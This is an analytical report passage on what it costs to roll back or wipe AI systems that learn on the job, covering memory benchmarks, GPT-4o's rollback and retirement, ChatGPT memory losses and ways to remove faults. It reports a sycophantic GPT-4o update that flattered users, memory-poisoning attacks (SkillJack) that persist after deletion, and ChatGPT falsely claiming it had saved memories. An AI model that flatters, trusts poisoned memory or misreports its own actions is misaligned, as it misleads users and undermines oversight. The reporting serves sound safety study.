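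*When Memory Lies* (2026) reported more serious consequences in a test where agents had to cross a simulated area with deadly squares. An agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached its goal in 14.4 per cent of attempts when it relied on an outdated memory of the area, and died in 74.4 per cent. With no memory, it reached its goal in 28.8 per cent and died in 28.0 per cent.

In such cases the reversion cost is negative, but only for a full wipe. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would bring back notes that are at least as old, including some the agent has since corrected. In the database task, for example, the researchers renamed a table halfway through and changed where some prices and dates were stored. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the change would go back to looking in the wrong places. After a big change in a company's business, an owner may therefore be better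 off wiping the agent's notes than restoring last month's.

Accumulated learning can also stop helping an agent without making it worse. Asawa and colleagues separately measured gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, before the agent had received any feedback on the new conditions. ACE and the full-conversation version of GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on those first problems. Most of their advantage came from repeated practice under the same conditions, so reverting them just after a change would have reduced their performance very little.

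### Learning stored in weights

All 12 systems in that benchmark stored their learning as text. Experiments with weight updates are rarer, and they usually test smaller models.

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an agent change its own weights between periods of work. The agent used a 27-billion-parameter model and carried out household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding an alarm clock and taking it to a lamp. It reviewed its past attempts and found that about a third of its steps had produced no action, because it had reasoned until it ran out of space. It then wrote a small change to one part of its weights, tested the changed version against the old one, and kept the change only if a final test on reserved tasks confirmed the benefit.

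On new tasks, the changed agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time and the original 41.6 per cent, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the possible improvement. Restoring the original weights would reduce the agent's successes by about 8 per cent. The changed agent also wasted fewer steps and produced about 8 per cent less text per attempt, so reverting it would make it slower.

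The agent had four nights to improve itself but kept only one change. The cost of reverting the agent rose once and then stayed level. Three smaller models in the same family never found a change that held up, so even this modest gain may require a capable model.

The agent learned a general working habit, which also helped in rooms where it had never practised. The result therefore provides little evidence about the value of learning one company's customers and procedures through weight updates. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by the AI memory company Engram, comes closer to that case. Engram gave models a fixed set of notes about an organisation and trained their weights on practice questions. The organisations included an invented law firm and Engram itself. Training raised accuracy on new questions by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with the same model given the same notes but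 no training.

A company that restored the original weights but kept all the notes would lose that improvement. It would also lose it if it exported the agent's notes to another model, which supports the view that text captures only part of what a system can learn. The trained model still did better than the untrained one after edits to the notes totalling 23 million tokens.

Lorica describes a larger gain from weight updates. A model with 9 billion parameters learned from a stronger model's guidance while two users shared it, and its success rate on unfamiliar puzzles rose from about 18 to 62 per cent. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the software around it, which a restored copy would also have to relearn.

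### Whether the loss grows with experience

The best test of long practice comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which had agents play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and the part the agents played takes a person two to four hours. The agents could take notes and were told that only their last attempts would count.

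Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that agents barely improved over as many as 30 attempts. The agents stuck to a few strategies and kept making the same tactical mistakes, so wiping their notes would have removed almost no skill at the game.

To measure gain more directly, Epoch AI then compared agents that had ten attempts with agents that had two. At first, the gains from the extra attempts were close to zero or negative. By October, most leading models gained two to three of the game's 21 objectives, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one version of the test, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes.

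Giving agents more practice made much less difference than using a better model. Epoch AI stopped giving agents 18 attempts because the last eight had little effect. An outside audit suggested that the test might hold agents back, since agents often filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI agreed that the test probably does not show the most an agent could learn, but wanted to see how well agents organised their own notes.

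A large gain can also come from a single discovery. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. If an agent's advantage comes from one trick, its owner can write the trick down before reverting the agent and lose very little.

In the furniture forecasts, the best system also levelled off early, improving by its third forecast and then staying about as good. Its radio map kept improving for longer because new transmitters kept appearing during the 90 scans. This fits the idea that the value of learning keeps rising only while there is something new to learn from the work. That value can also fall, as it did in the visual puzzles Zhang and colleagues used.

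Most studies measure improvement only once, so they can't show whether a second round of learning adds to the first or replaces it, which an owner would need to know. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that researchers usually improve an agent against one fixed set of tasks and report the result as if it were a lasting property of the method.

The experiments therefore only partly support the claim that reverting costs more as a system ages. The cost often rises over the first few tasks, with little sign of a further rise after that. It has risen more clearly from one generation of models to the next. An agent installed in 2027 could cost more to revert after a month than a 2025 agent did after a year, because it learns better.

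### From a score to a cost

Gain measures how much worse an agent performs after a wipe, but not how long the drop lasts. In the patch-or-revert model, the total loss depends on both. The sales forecaster needed about three forecasts to learn its job, and the imaginary retailer makes one a year, so a wiped agent would take about three years to recover if the retailer had not kept its old sales figures. The database agent would lose an even larger share of its score, but it could relearn the tables in an afternoon if people kept asking it questions.

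Wiping an agent's accumulated learning can also slow its work without lowering the quality of the result. In experiments on agents that do machine-learning research, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures separately how earlier experience affects an agent's starting point, its search for improvements and its final result. An agent without that experience might need many more attempts to find an equally good solution, and the main effect on a company would be a higher computing bill.

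None of these experiments measures how much reverting an agent disrupts the people who have adapted to it. That disruption can be large even when the agent's learning hasn't improved its performance. The experiments also compare an agent that has all its accumulated memory with one that has none, so they don't measure the smaller loss from restoring a recent clean checkpoint.

For text memory, the best results imply that a full wipe would lower an agent's score by about a quarter to a half when what it learns from one task helps with the next. When the tasks are unconnected, the loss would often be close to zero. The wipe would raise the score if the agent had drawn the wrong lessons or kept trusting facts that had changed. A reversion that halves an agent's performance for a week is a nuisance, but one that halves it for a year could do more harm than a moderate fault.

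A company can run its own test instead of relying on these averages. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. Repeating the comparison every few months on the company's own work would show whether its reversion cost was still rising, which no published benchmark has yet run long enough to show.

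## What happened when deployed models were rolled back or withdrawn

Benchmarks can estimate how much worse an agent would work without what it has learned, but not how its owner and users would react to the loss. The best-documented evidence of such reactions comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model and began rolling it back three days later. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then brought it back for another six months after widespread protest.

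### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

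OpenAI used a patch to limit the damage while it prepared to revert the model, so owners of AI systems don't always have to choose between patching and reverting.

The fault came from training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

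Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval had made the sycophancy look like an improvement. A company that uses customer satisfaction to measure the value of what its agent has learned could make the same mistake and overvalue a habit it ought to remove.

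### Why this reversion was cheap

Users had the April update to GPT-4o for only three days before they went back to a version they already knew. The previous GPT-4o update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dates from 27 March, so the restored version was probably about a month old. Rolling back also removed some improvements, since OpenAI had intended the April update to make GPT-4o better at technical problems and at choosing when to save a memory. But OpenAI could try to include them in a later version.

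GPT-4o was also a frozen model, so restoring the old weights destroyed no on-the-job learning.

Quick detection would have kept the reversion cheap even for a system that did learn, provided that its copy from three days earlier was clean. In the patch-or-revert model, an agent's first three days of learning are worth about $4,200, and three days at week 26 are worth about $325, while patching left $40,000 of harm.

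ChatGPT had a text memory at the time, stored separately from the model. In its account, OpenAI described restoring the model but didn't mention removing memories that the flattering version had saved. Any such memories presumably remained available to the restored version. OpenAI had also seen users' memories worsen the flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so in general.

In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had detected more responses with flagged content. A less obvious fault lasted from 10 January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in its "Extended" setting, until 4 February, when it restored the old level. Even after 25 days, OpenAI only had to change a setting to undo the mistake, and no learning depended on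 that setting.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 8 August | Announced that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o |
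| 12 August | Put GPT-4o back on the menu for all paying users |
| 15 August | Made GPT-5's default manner warmer |
| 27 September | Confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with an exception for some business uses |
| 3 April | Ended the business exception |

The first withdrawal came without a transition period. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from a personal account as soon as it received GPT-5. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. He also promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

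OpenAI (2026) later said it restored GPT-4o because some paying users had needed more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. In the same period, OpenAI also planned to retire ChatGPT's older voice mode after 30 days, but in September it kept the mode available because some users found it special, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

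OpenAI justified the final retirement by pointing to its newer models, which had better personalities, gave more help with creative work, and let users adjust the warmth of responses. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that share was small partly because people on the free plan could not choose it. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them would be about 700,000 people.

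After restoring GPT-4o and before retiring it, OpenAI also patched the service without changing the model. If a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch it to another model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Some users objected to this too. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts with explicit demands opposed such interventions in how the model behaved.

Businesses had 49 more days than other users to adapt. They could keep GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations temporary access to some older models if their work relies on one. OpenAI evidently accepts that a company may have built procedures around a particular model, but expects the company to rebuild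 them.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects models to other programs. But on 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Wu found that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so developers, who depend on OpenAI to keep old checkpoints available, could not return to the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had used.

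### What users said they had lost

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13 per cent described practical dependence on GPT-4o, and about 27 per cent described an emotional bond with it.

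The practical complaints came from users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to phrase requests, and built procedures around the kind of output it gave. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. With GPT-5, these users had to find out again which requests worked and which answers they could trust.

Only the users had learned; they had become better at using GPT-4o, which had not itself improved at their work. In the patch-or-revert model, their learning corresponds to the hours that employees need to readjust to a restored agent.

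Other complaints were emotional. People described GPT-4o as a friend, a source of comfort or a member of the family, and some wrote that they were grieving. One user had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. Someone who has lost a familiar tool can learn to use the next one, perhaps within days, but better performance may not help someone who misses a companion. One user wrote that it didn't matter whether the new model was smarter.

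Of the 192 posts in Lai's sample that described practical dependence, 93 also expressed attachment. The other 99, about 7 per cent of the sample, described only a practical loss.

Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model classified them, and 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent cited trust and a continuing relationship, 31 per cent cited the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11 per cent cited personalised support or a history of working together, the reason closest to accumulated learning. Almost two-thirds of that 11 per cent also mentioned trust or the relationship.

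These percentages can't show how much time or money users lost when GPT-4o was withdrawn. The samples consist of people who chose to protest, and Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts per account. Someone who spent two days adapting to GPT-5 and then moved on had little reason to join, so the posts may understate practical losses. The classification is also uncertain. When a person checked 200 of Wu's posts against the combined judgment of five language models, agreement on the category of personalised support and shared history was only moderate.

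ChatGPT kept the text of people's old conversations, which opened in GPT-5. Users who still felt a loss missed the way a particular earlier model had responded to that text.

### Whether attachment stops companies and regulators from changing a model

Users' attachment to a model, like what the model learns on the job, grows with use, so both could make the model harder to change. Naito (2025) argued in *The GPT-4o Shock* that providers and regulators can easily alter or withdraw a model only for a limited period, because as more people come to treat it as a companion, they resist even changes that would make it safer.

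Naito analysed 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's withdrawal. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Only 8 of the 150 were mainly about habits of use or effects on daily life. The difference between the languages suggests that users in some countries may resist a change more strongly than users in others. But the argument is about how resistance develops over months, which a two-day sample can't show.

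The later history of GPT-4o is a better test, and it counts against the idea that the period closes permanently. Wu found that posting was highest around the February retirement, exceeding the August peak, but OpenAI still retired the model.

Resistance had still delayed the change by 190 days. During that time, OpenAI adjusted its newer models to suit people who liked GPT-4o, and most users moved on. Most users' attachment to the old model may have faded before OpenAI withdrew it for good. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in a popular model could not wait six months for users' attachment to fade.

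The delay may also have affected users' safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each conversation five times and used a language model to score the 2,100 replies. GPT-4o scored 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although protesters had complained that newer models lacked empathy.

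GPT-5-mini scored 9.20 for recognising a crisis, against 8.41 for GPT-4o. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 on this measure in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.70 against 9.28, so keeping it was not worse for users in every respect. The comparison used the smallest GPT-5 model, and the full version might have scored differently. While GPT-4o remained available, OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to other models, which may have reduced the risk of missed crises.

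How a company makes a change can affect how much users resist it. Among the 31 posts in Lai's sample that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. OpenAI later gave users more time with some models. When it introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept GPT-5 available for three months, and in May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3. But GPT-4o's users protested its final retirement more than they had the first time, despite 15 days' notice.

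No regulator tried to remove GPT-4o, so the episode tests Naito's argument only as it applies to companies. A regulator doesn't lose subscribers when it makes an unpopular decision, although protests may influence the politicians who oversee it.

### Why GPT-4o is only a partial test

GPT-4o's weights did not change as people used it. User ratings could affect the model only when OpenAI trained and released a new version. OpenAI also replaced it with a newer model in August 2025, rather than reverting to an older one. The episode therefore shows that users lost something they valued when the model was withdrawn, and that OpenAI gave way to them for a time. It doesn't show what a company would do if reverting also destroyed months of the system's own learning.

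Reverting could be easier or harder for users than the replacement of GPT-4o was. Users who go back to an earlier version may still remember its habits, as they did after the April rollback. The August replacement was unfamiliar, but its new abilities made up for some of the disruption. An old checkpoint offers no new abilities, and if the system has been learning for a year, few users may remember how the checkpoint behaved.

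### When products lost their users' memories

Losses of text memory are more relevant to the argument because they remove what a system has gained from its users. On 6 November 2025, OpenAI began investigating missing memories in ChatGPT, according to the outage tracker IsDown's *Outage in ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's incident log records a partial recovery for some users and later a full one. Until the full recovery, people who had created memories during the incident could still find gaps. Restoring the memories from an older copy would leave such gaps, but the log doesn't give the cause.

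For a user, a memory fault is like an unannounced wipe. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users*, one person describes asking ChatGPT to remember a recipe and then finding the entire list of saved memories blank. Others reported the same problem, including one with a business account.

The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advised people to keep their own backups. But ChatGPT could not import memories in bulk, so users had to restore each one by typing "Remember that" followed by the fact. An agent's owner therefore needs a quick way to reload its notes as well as a saved copy of them.

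In *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes deleting more than 100 saved memories to reload them in a more organised form. ChatGPT then reported that it had saved new memories when it had not. This is one person's experience, in a summary written by ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. It does suggest testing the reload before deleting anything.

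OpenAI had begun to offer a partial remedy on 15 October, three weeks before the November incident. It let Plus and Pro subscribers view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories, at first only on the web.

When a service closes, users may lose everything their companion had gathered about them. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate, an AI companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others believed it could exist only in the original app and mourned it as they would a death. Even with the same conversations saved, users could therefore disagree about how much of a companion's value a copy would preserve.

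No owner in these cases weighed the value of what the system had learned against a fault in it. ChatGPT's memories disappeared by accident, and OpenAI had good reason to recover them. Deciding whether to restore them would have been harder if they had contained a harmful error.

### Systems that learn through weight updates

Cursor updates its models' weights from live use. It also trains them in simulated settings, but finds it much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the work. Training on real programmers' reactions avoids errors in simulating that person, and the models learn things from it that Cursor could not easily teach them in simulation.

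Cursor's own figures give a rough idea of what it would lose by reverting its Tab model to an earlier version. In September 2025 it released a version trained on live use. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains that the training taught Tab to make a suggestion only when a programmer was likely enough to accept it. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

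If both figures are relative to the previous version, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent. Reverting Tab would leave programmers with almost as much useful help, but the main drawback would be interruption, because they would see about 27 per cent more suggestions. daily.dev reports that live training also cut Composer's delays by 10.3 per cent, so reverting Composer would make it slower and slightly less useful.

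Reverting a single update would lose far less learning than this. When a new checkpoint appears every few hours, the previous one contains nearly all of the same learning. Cursor can therefore undo a bad update with little loss if it notices the fault on the same day. It has not described a fault that developed gradually over several months.

Cursor's case also differs from that of a support agent that has learned how one company works, because Cursor trains shared models that pick up general habits from many programmers. Each customer benefits from what the others have taught the model, but none loses knowledge specific to them when Cursor restores an older version.

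### Companies' own figures for the value of memory

The reports of the largest benefits from agent memory come from suppliers and their customers. Rakuten reported a 27 per cent cost saving, which implies that wiping its agents' memory would raise the cost of the work by about 37 per cent. Its other figure implies that errors would rise 33-fold. Which increase matters more depends on what it costs Rakuten to find and correct an error.

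Suppliers have an interest in publicising such results. Anthropic promotes memory and dreaming as a way to create "self-learning systems", and a Rakuten speaker joined its staff on stage at its 2026 developer conference in Tokyo. A company is more likely to feature customers who benefited from its product than those who saw no difference, so these figures probably overstate the typical benefit.

They also provide little evidence about whether the benefit keeps growing, since an agent could fix most of its first-pass errors in a week by learning a few basic facts about a company. Harvey's sixfold rise in completed tasks has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure how the agents changed over time.

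There appears to be no public record of a company reverting a system that had months of on-the-job learning. One possible explanation is that owners prefer to patch such systems. Another is that agents with lasting memory are new, and few may have developed a fault serious enough to justify reverting them. A company that did revert its own support agent would also have little reason to announce it.

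## Whether a fault can be removed while the learning is kept

Owners have to choose between patching and reverting because AI systems store good and bad learning together. If the company in the refund example could remove only its agent's refund habit, it would not need to revert the agent, and the agent's age would hardly matter.

If the fault is in text memory, the company could try to remove it by deleting the faulty entry, or by restoring a clean checkpoint and copying the good notes back into it. If the fault is in the weights, the company could remove an added set of weights or try to make the model unlearn the fault. In either case, it could also restore a clean version and teach it again from filtered records of past work.

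### Deleting a memory entry

Deleting one entry takes seconds and keeps all the others. This was nearly all it took to fix Illingworth's research tool, because the fault came from a single line. Deletion works if the agent has not used the faulty entry to write anything else.

Agents often use old entries to write new ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening, the assistant saves the code as a fact and writes a summary of the day. A week later, it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. If Alice then asks it to forget her message and the software deletes only the message, the code may remain in all three later entries. Researchers call such entries the message's descendants.

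A false note about refunds could spread in the same way. Over the following weeks, the support agent might use it to write a guide to handling complaints, a template for apologies, and a rule that sends customers with late parcels to the refunds team. Deleting the note would leave all three in place. The rule might not look wrong, because it doesn't mention the refund policy it was based on.

Later learning can also depend on a faulty entry without repeating any of it. Customers who receive an unauthorised refund will probably be pleased, but the agent may conclude that its wording pleased them and save that wording as a good way to calm angry customers. A search for notes about refunds would miss that note.

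*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes an experiment, SkillJack, in which attackers planted records that an agent turned into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80 per cent of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded. The attackers intended their influence to end up in a skill, so an accidental fault may spread less reliably.

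Ordinary memory software does little to stop an agent from using outdated information. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems after a source had been deleted or corrected, or a tool had changed. Between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected entries remained available to the agent. In at least 92 per cent of later runs, the agent used information that was no longer valid.

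Some systems "forget" an entry by making it less likely to come up while keeping it in storage, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. An owner who wants to remove a fault therefore needs to check what the software's delete command does. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces left in summaries, search indexes and copies can bring a problem back after an apparent clean-up.

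### Finding everything that depended on the entry

To remove a fault completely, the owner needs a record of which entries influenced which. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking these dependencies between messages so that software can delete a faulty message along with the messages it influenced.

It is hard to tell which earlier material influenced a new memory, because a model may draw on anything it has just read. Ameur and colleagues therefore count everything in the model's context as a source. Their software encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying a source's key makes every memory descended from that source unreadable, even if nobody knows where those memories are.

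In one test, researchers planted secrets in conversations, asked the system to forget them, and then searched all its files with its current keys. They recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

This method also destroys many harmless memories. If a memory has *f* sources and the owner deletes a randomly chosen share *p* of all sources, the memory survives with probability of about

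(1 − p)^f

If the owner deletes 1 per cent of the messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one written from 100 has a 37 per cent chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1 per cent of turns erased 73 per cent of the memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four turns at a time. The shorter passages also led to better answers, so an owner can make faults easier to remove without making the agent less useful.

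The worst case is an entry that the agent reads before every task. Under this rule, everything the agent writes afterwards is a descendant of that entry, so removing the entry and its descendants would leave only what the agent had written before it, just as a reversion would.

A narrower rule would count only the few most similar entries as sources. It would delete less, but it could miss a detail that the model had copied from something else.

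The owner can rebuild some of what is lost. Zhao and colleagues first take all the affected entries out of use, then try to reconstruct them from material that is still valid, and restore only those that pass a check. The table shows how many of the potentially repairable descendants they restored when they attempted every possible repair.

| What happened to the source | Restored in tool-use tasks | Restored in long-running memory tasks |
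|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted it | 24.6% | 5.5% |
| Someone corrected it | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| The tool it described changed | 38.7% | 18.4% |

Correcting a source saved far more of its descendants than deleting it did, because the software had something to rebuild them from. The company should therefore replace the false refund note with the real policy instead of deleting it. More than half of the repairable descendants were still lost in every case, although unaffected entries stayed in use throughout.

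A version that made only the most worthwhile repairs restored over 90 per cent as many entries at 57 to 76 per cent of the cost. It also kept every invalid entry out of use, but only because the researchers gave it a complete record of what had influenced what.

Without such a record, a company can repair only the descendants it finds. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to cover every route by which the fault could return, because an attacker needs only one. They recommend isolating suspect entries and recording their connections before deleting anything, because deleting first can destroy the evidence needed to find the rest.

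### Restoring a checkpoint and copying notes back

A company can start from a clean checkpoint and add back the good notes written since, instead of searching the current memory for everything bad. Any later note is lost unless a reviewer approves it, so a hidden descendant of the fault can return only if a reviewer lets it in.

Reviewing the agent's notes may be cheap compared with losing them. If the agent has written 400 notes since the checkpoint and a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends two minutes on each, the review costs about $670. Reviewing 4,000 notes would cost about $6,700, while 26 weeks of learning were worth $92,600 in the patch-or-revert model.

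Notes are hard to judge one at a time. A reviewer may approve the rule that sends late-parcel customers to the refunds team because nothing in it looks wrong. A note may also depend on another that the reviewer has rejected, or on a definition that has changed. "Reply to priority customers within an hour" means something different if the company has since redefined a priority customer. *MemShift* (2026) found that several formats for moving memory between systems record where an entry came from, but none records which version of a definition the entry relied on.

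The company therefore has to test the restored agent as well as read its notes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing on fresh cases and comparing important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. Comparing each new version only with the one before can miss a series of small losses. The proposal has not been tried on a real agent.

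*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* provides better experimental evidence for restoring an earlier state while keeping the lessons learned since. Its software saves a checkpoint before every action. When an attempt goes wrong, it looks for the latest checkpoint that is free of the problem, so the agent loses as little progress as possible. It keeps the goal, facts about the surroundings, a history of earlier attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure outside the checkpoints.

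The researchers compared the full method with each half of it on simulated science tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No special recovery method | 67.89% |
| Rollback without lessons | 69.37% |
| Lessons without rollback | 70.48% |
| Rollback with lessons | 76.75% |

Neither writing down lessons nor going back to an earlier state helped much alone. An agent that only writes down lessons still has to deal with the effects of its mistake, and one that only goes back may repeat it. Across three sets of tasks, the full method, which does both, beat the best alternative by an average of 3 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It came second in one of the nine combinations of model and task.

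The method works within a single task and starts a new memory for the next one. In the science tests, an attempt averaged about 42 steps, whereas a company reverting its support agent would have to sort through months of lessons, some of them from work that nobody recognised as faulty at the time. Even within one task, a wrong diagnosis sometimes sent the agent back to an approach that didn't work.

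### How rarely agents can go back

Most research on agents with lasting memory focuses on saving and finding information. Of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents*, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 with any form of rollback.

Those 27 works cover three different abilities: restoring stored information, undoing a partly completed task, and reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Almost certainly fewer than 27 deal with outside effects. The count also comes from a selection of research and leaves out products on sale, some of which do keep old versions of an agent's memory.

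Rollback is difficult partly because an agent has to prepare for it while it works. If it doesn't record which memory led to which action, nobody can later list the actions that a bad memory caused. The company might correct the refund note and still not know which customers had received a promise because of it.

### A design that keeps the latest learning

Some software deliberately avoids reverting to an earlier version. *SkillZip Pro* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shortens an agent's skill bundles, which are folders of instructions, reference documents and scripts that fill up with repetition as the agent learns. The program removed 38 per cent of the text from a skill that a business was using to moderate content, without reducing the quality of the work.

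When the agent learns something new, SkillZip Pro adds the change to the bundle word for word, then tries to shorten the result. If the shortened version fails its checks, the program publishes the unshortened version. It does not return to the previous bundle after a valid patch, because that "would discard learned behavior".

This is the opposite of the design in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, which restores an earlier state and carries only the lessons forward. Each design suits the errors it addresses. A failed attempt to shorten a document doesn't show whether its contents are true, so there is no reason for SkillZip Pro to discard them. The other design handles errors in the agent's own actions, where keeping the results would keep the problem.

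SkillZip Pro's rule does not cover a fault in the learning itself. If the new material taught the support agent to promise unauthorised refunds, the program would preserve that fault. The company would need a separate test to detect the fault and a separate way to remove it.

Keeping the existing version can be risky too. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found, in tests of access permissions, file restrictions and user consent, that rejecting an update could leave in place a failure the tests had already detected. If the company rejects a repair because it makes the agent slower, the agent will keep promising refunds while the engineers prepare another repair, unless the company restricts the agent in the meantime.

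Selective repair is easier when a system stores what it has learned as separate, explicit rules. *ANNEAL* uses a chart of procedures in which each step lists its conditions. If a hotel booking fails because the company card doesn't work on certain dates, the software adds a check for those dates to the booking step. It also records where the change came from and what to undo if it proves wrong. In tests with recurring faults, the repaired agent stopped failing, while two agents without such repairs still failed in 72 to 100 per cent of new cases. No repair had to be undone in the main runs, so those runs don't show how well the undo function works.

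### Removing an added set of weights

Low-rank adaptation adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to a model. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly and takes very little effort, but it reverts everything that adapter learned.

Using several adapters can reduce the loss. If the support agent had separate adapters for tone, products and complaints, the company could remove the one for complaints and keep the others. This works only if training has kept the subjects apart. One conversation about a late parcel can teach the agent about all three, so the refund habit could end up in more than one adapter.

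Separating the learning by date creates a different problem, because later learning can depend on earlier learning. Suppose the company trains a new adapter every month on top of the earlier ones. April's adapter adjusts a model that already contains March's, so removing March's may change how April's works. A set of notes can have the same problem, but a person can read the notes to find the dependencies, which nobody can do with adapters.

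Chen and colleagues warn that combining adapters can undermine the safety tests that developers ran on each one alone. Removing an adapter raises the same concern, because the remaining combination may never have been tested. A company would have to test the whole agent again, including any stored plans or notes the agent wrote while using the faulty adapter.

Small adapters still take much less computing power to run than a separately trained model for each customer. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A person with their own set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for each answer. Customers with small adapters can share the main model and avoid most of this extra computation.

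### Teaching a clean version from filtered records

A company can also restore a version from before the fault and teach it again from the system's work records, leaving out those that caused the fault. The restored system regains what it can learn from the remaining records. The company needs complete logs, the right to store its customers' data long enough to reuse it, and a way to recognise the bad records.

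The results for text memory are promising. When Ameur and colleagues rebuilt erased memories from the surviving messages, the quality of the system's answers recovered. The rebuilding took one request to the model for each affected session or passage. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment was also promising.

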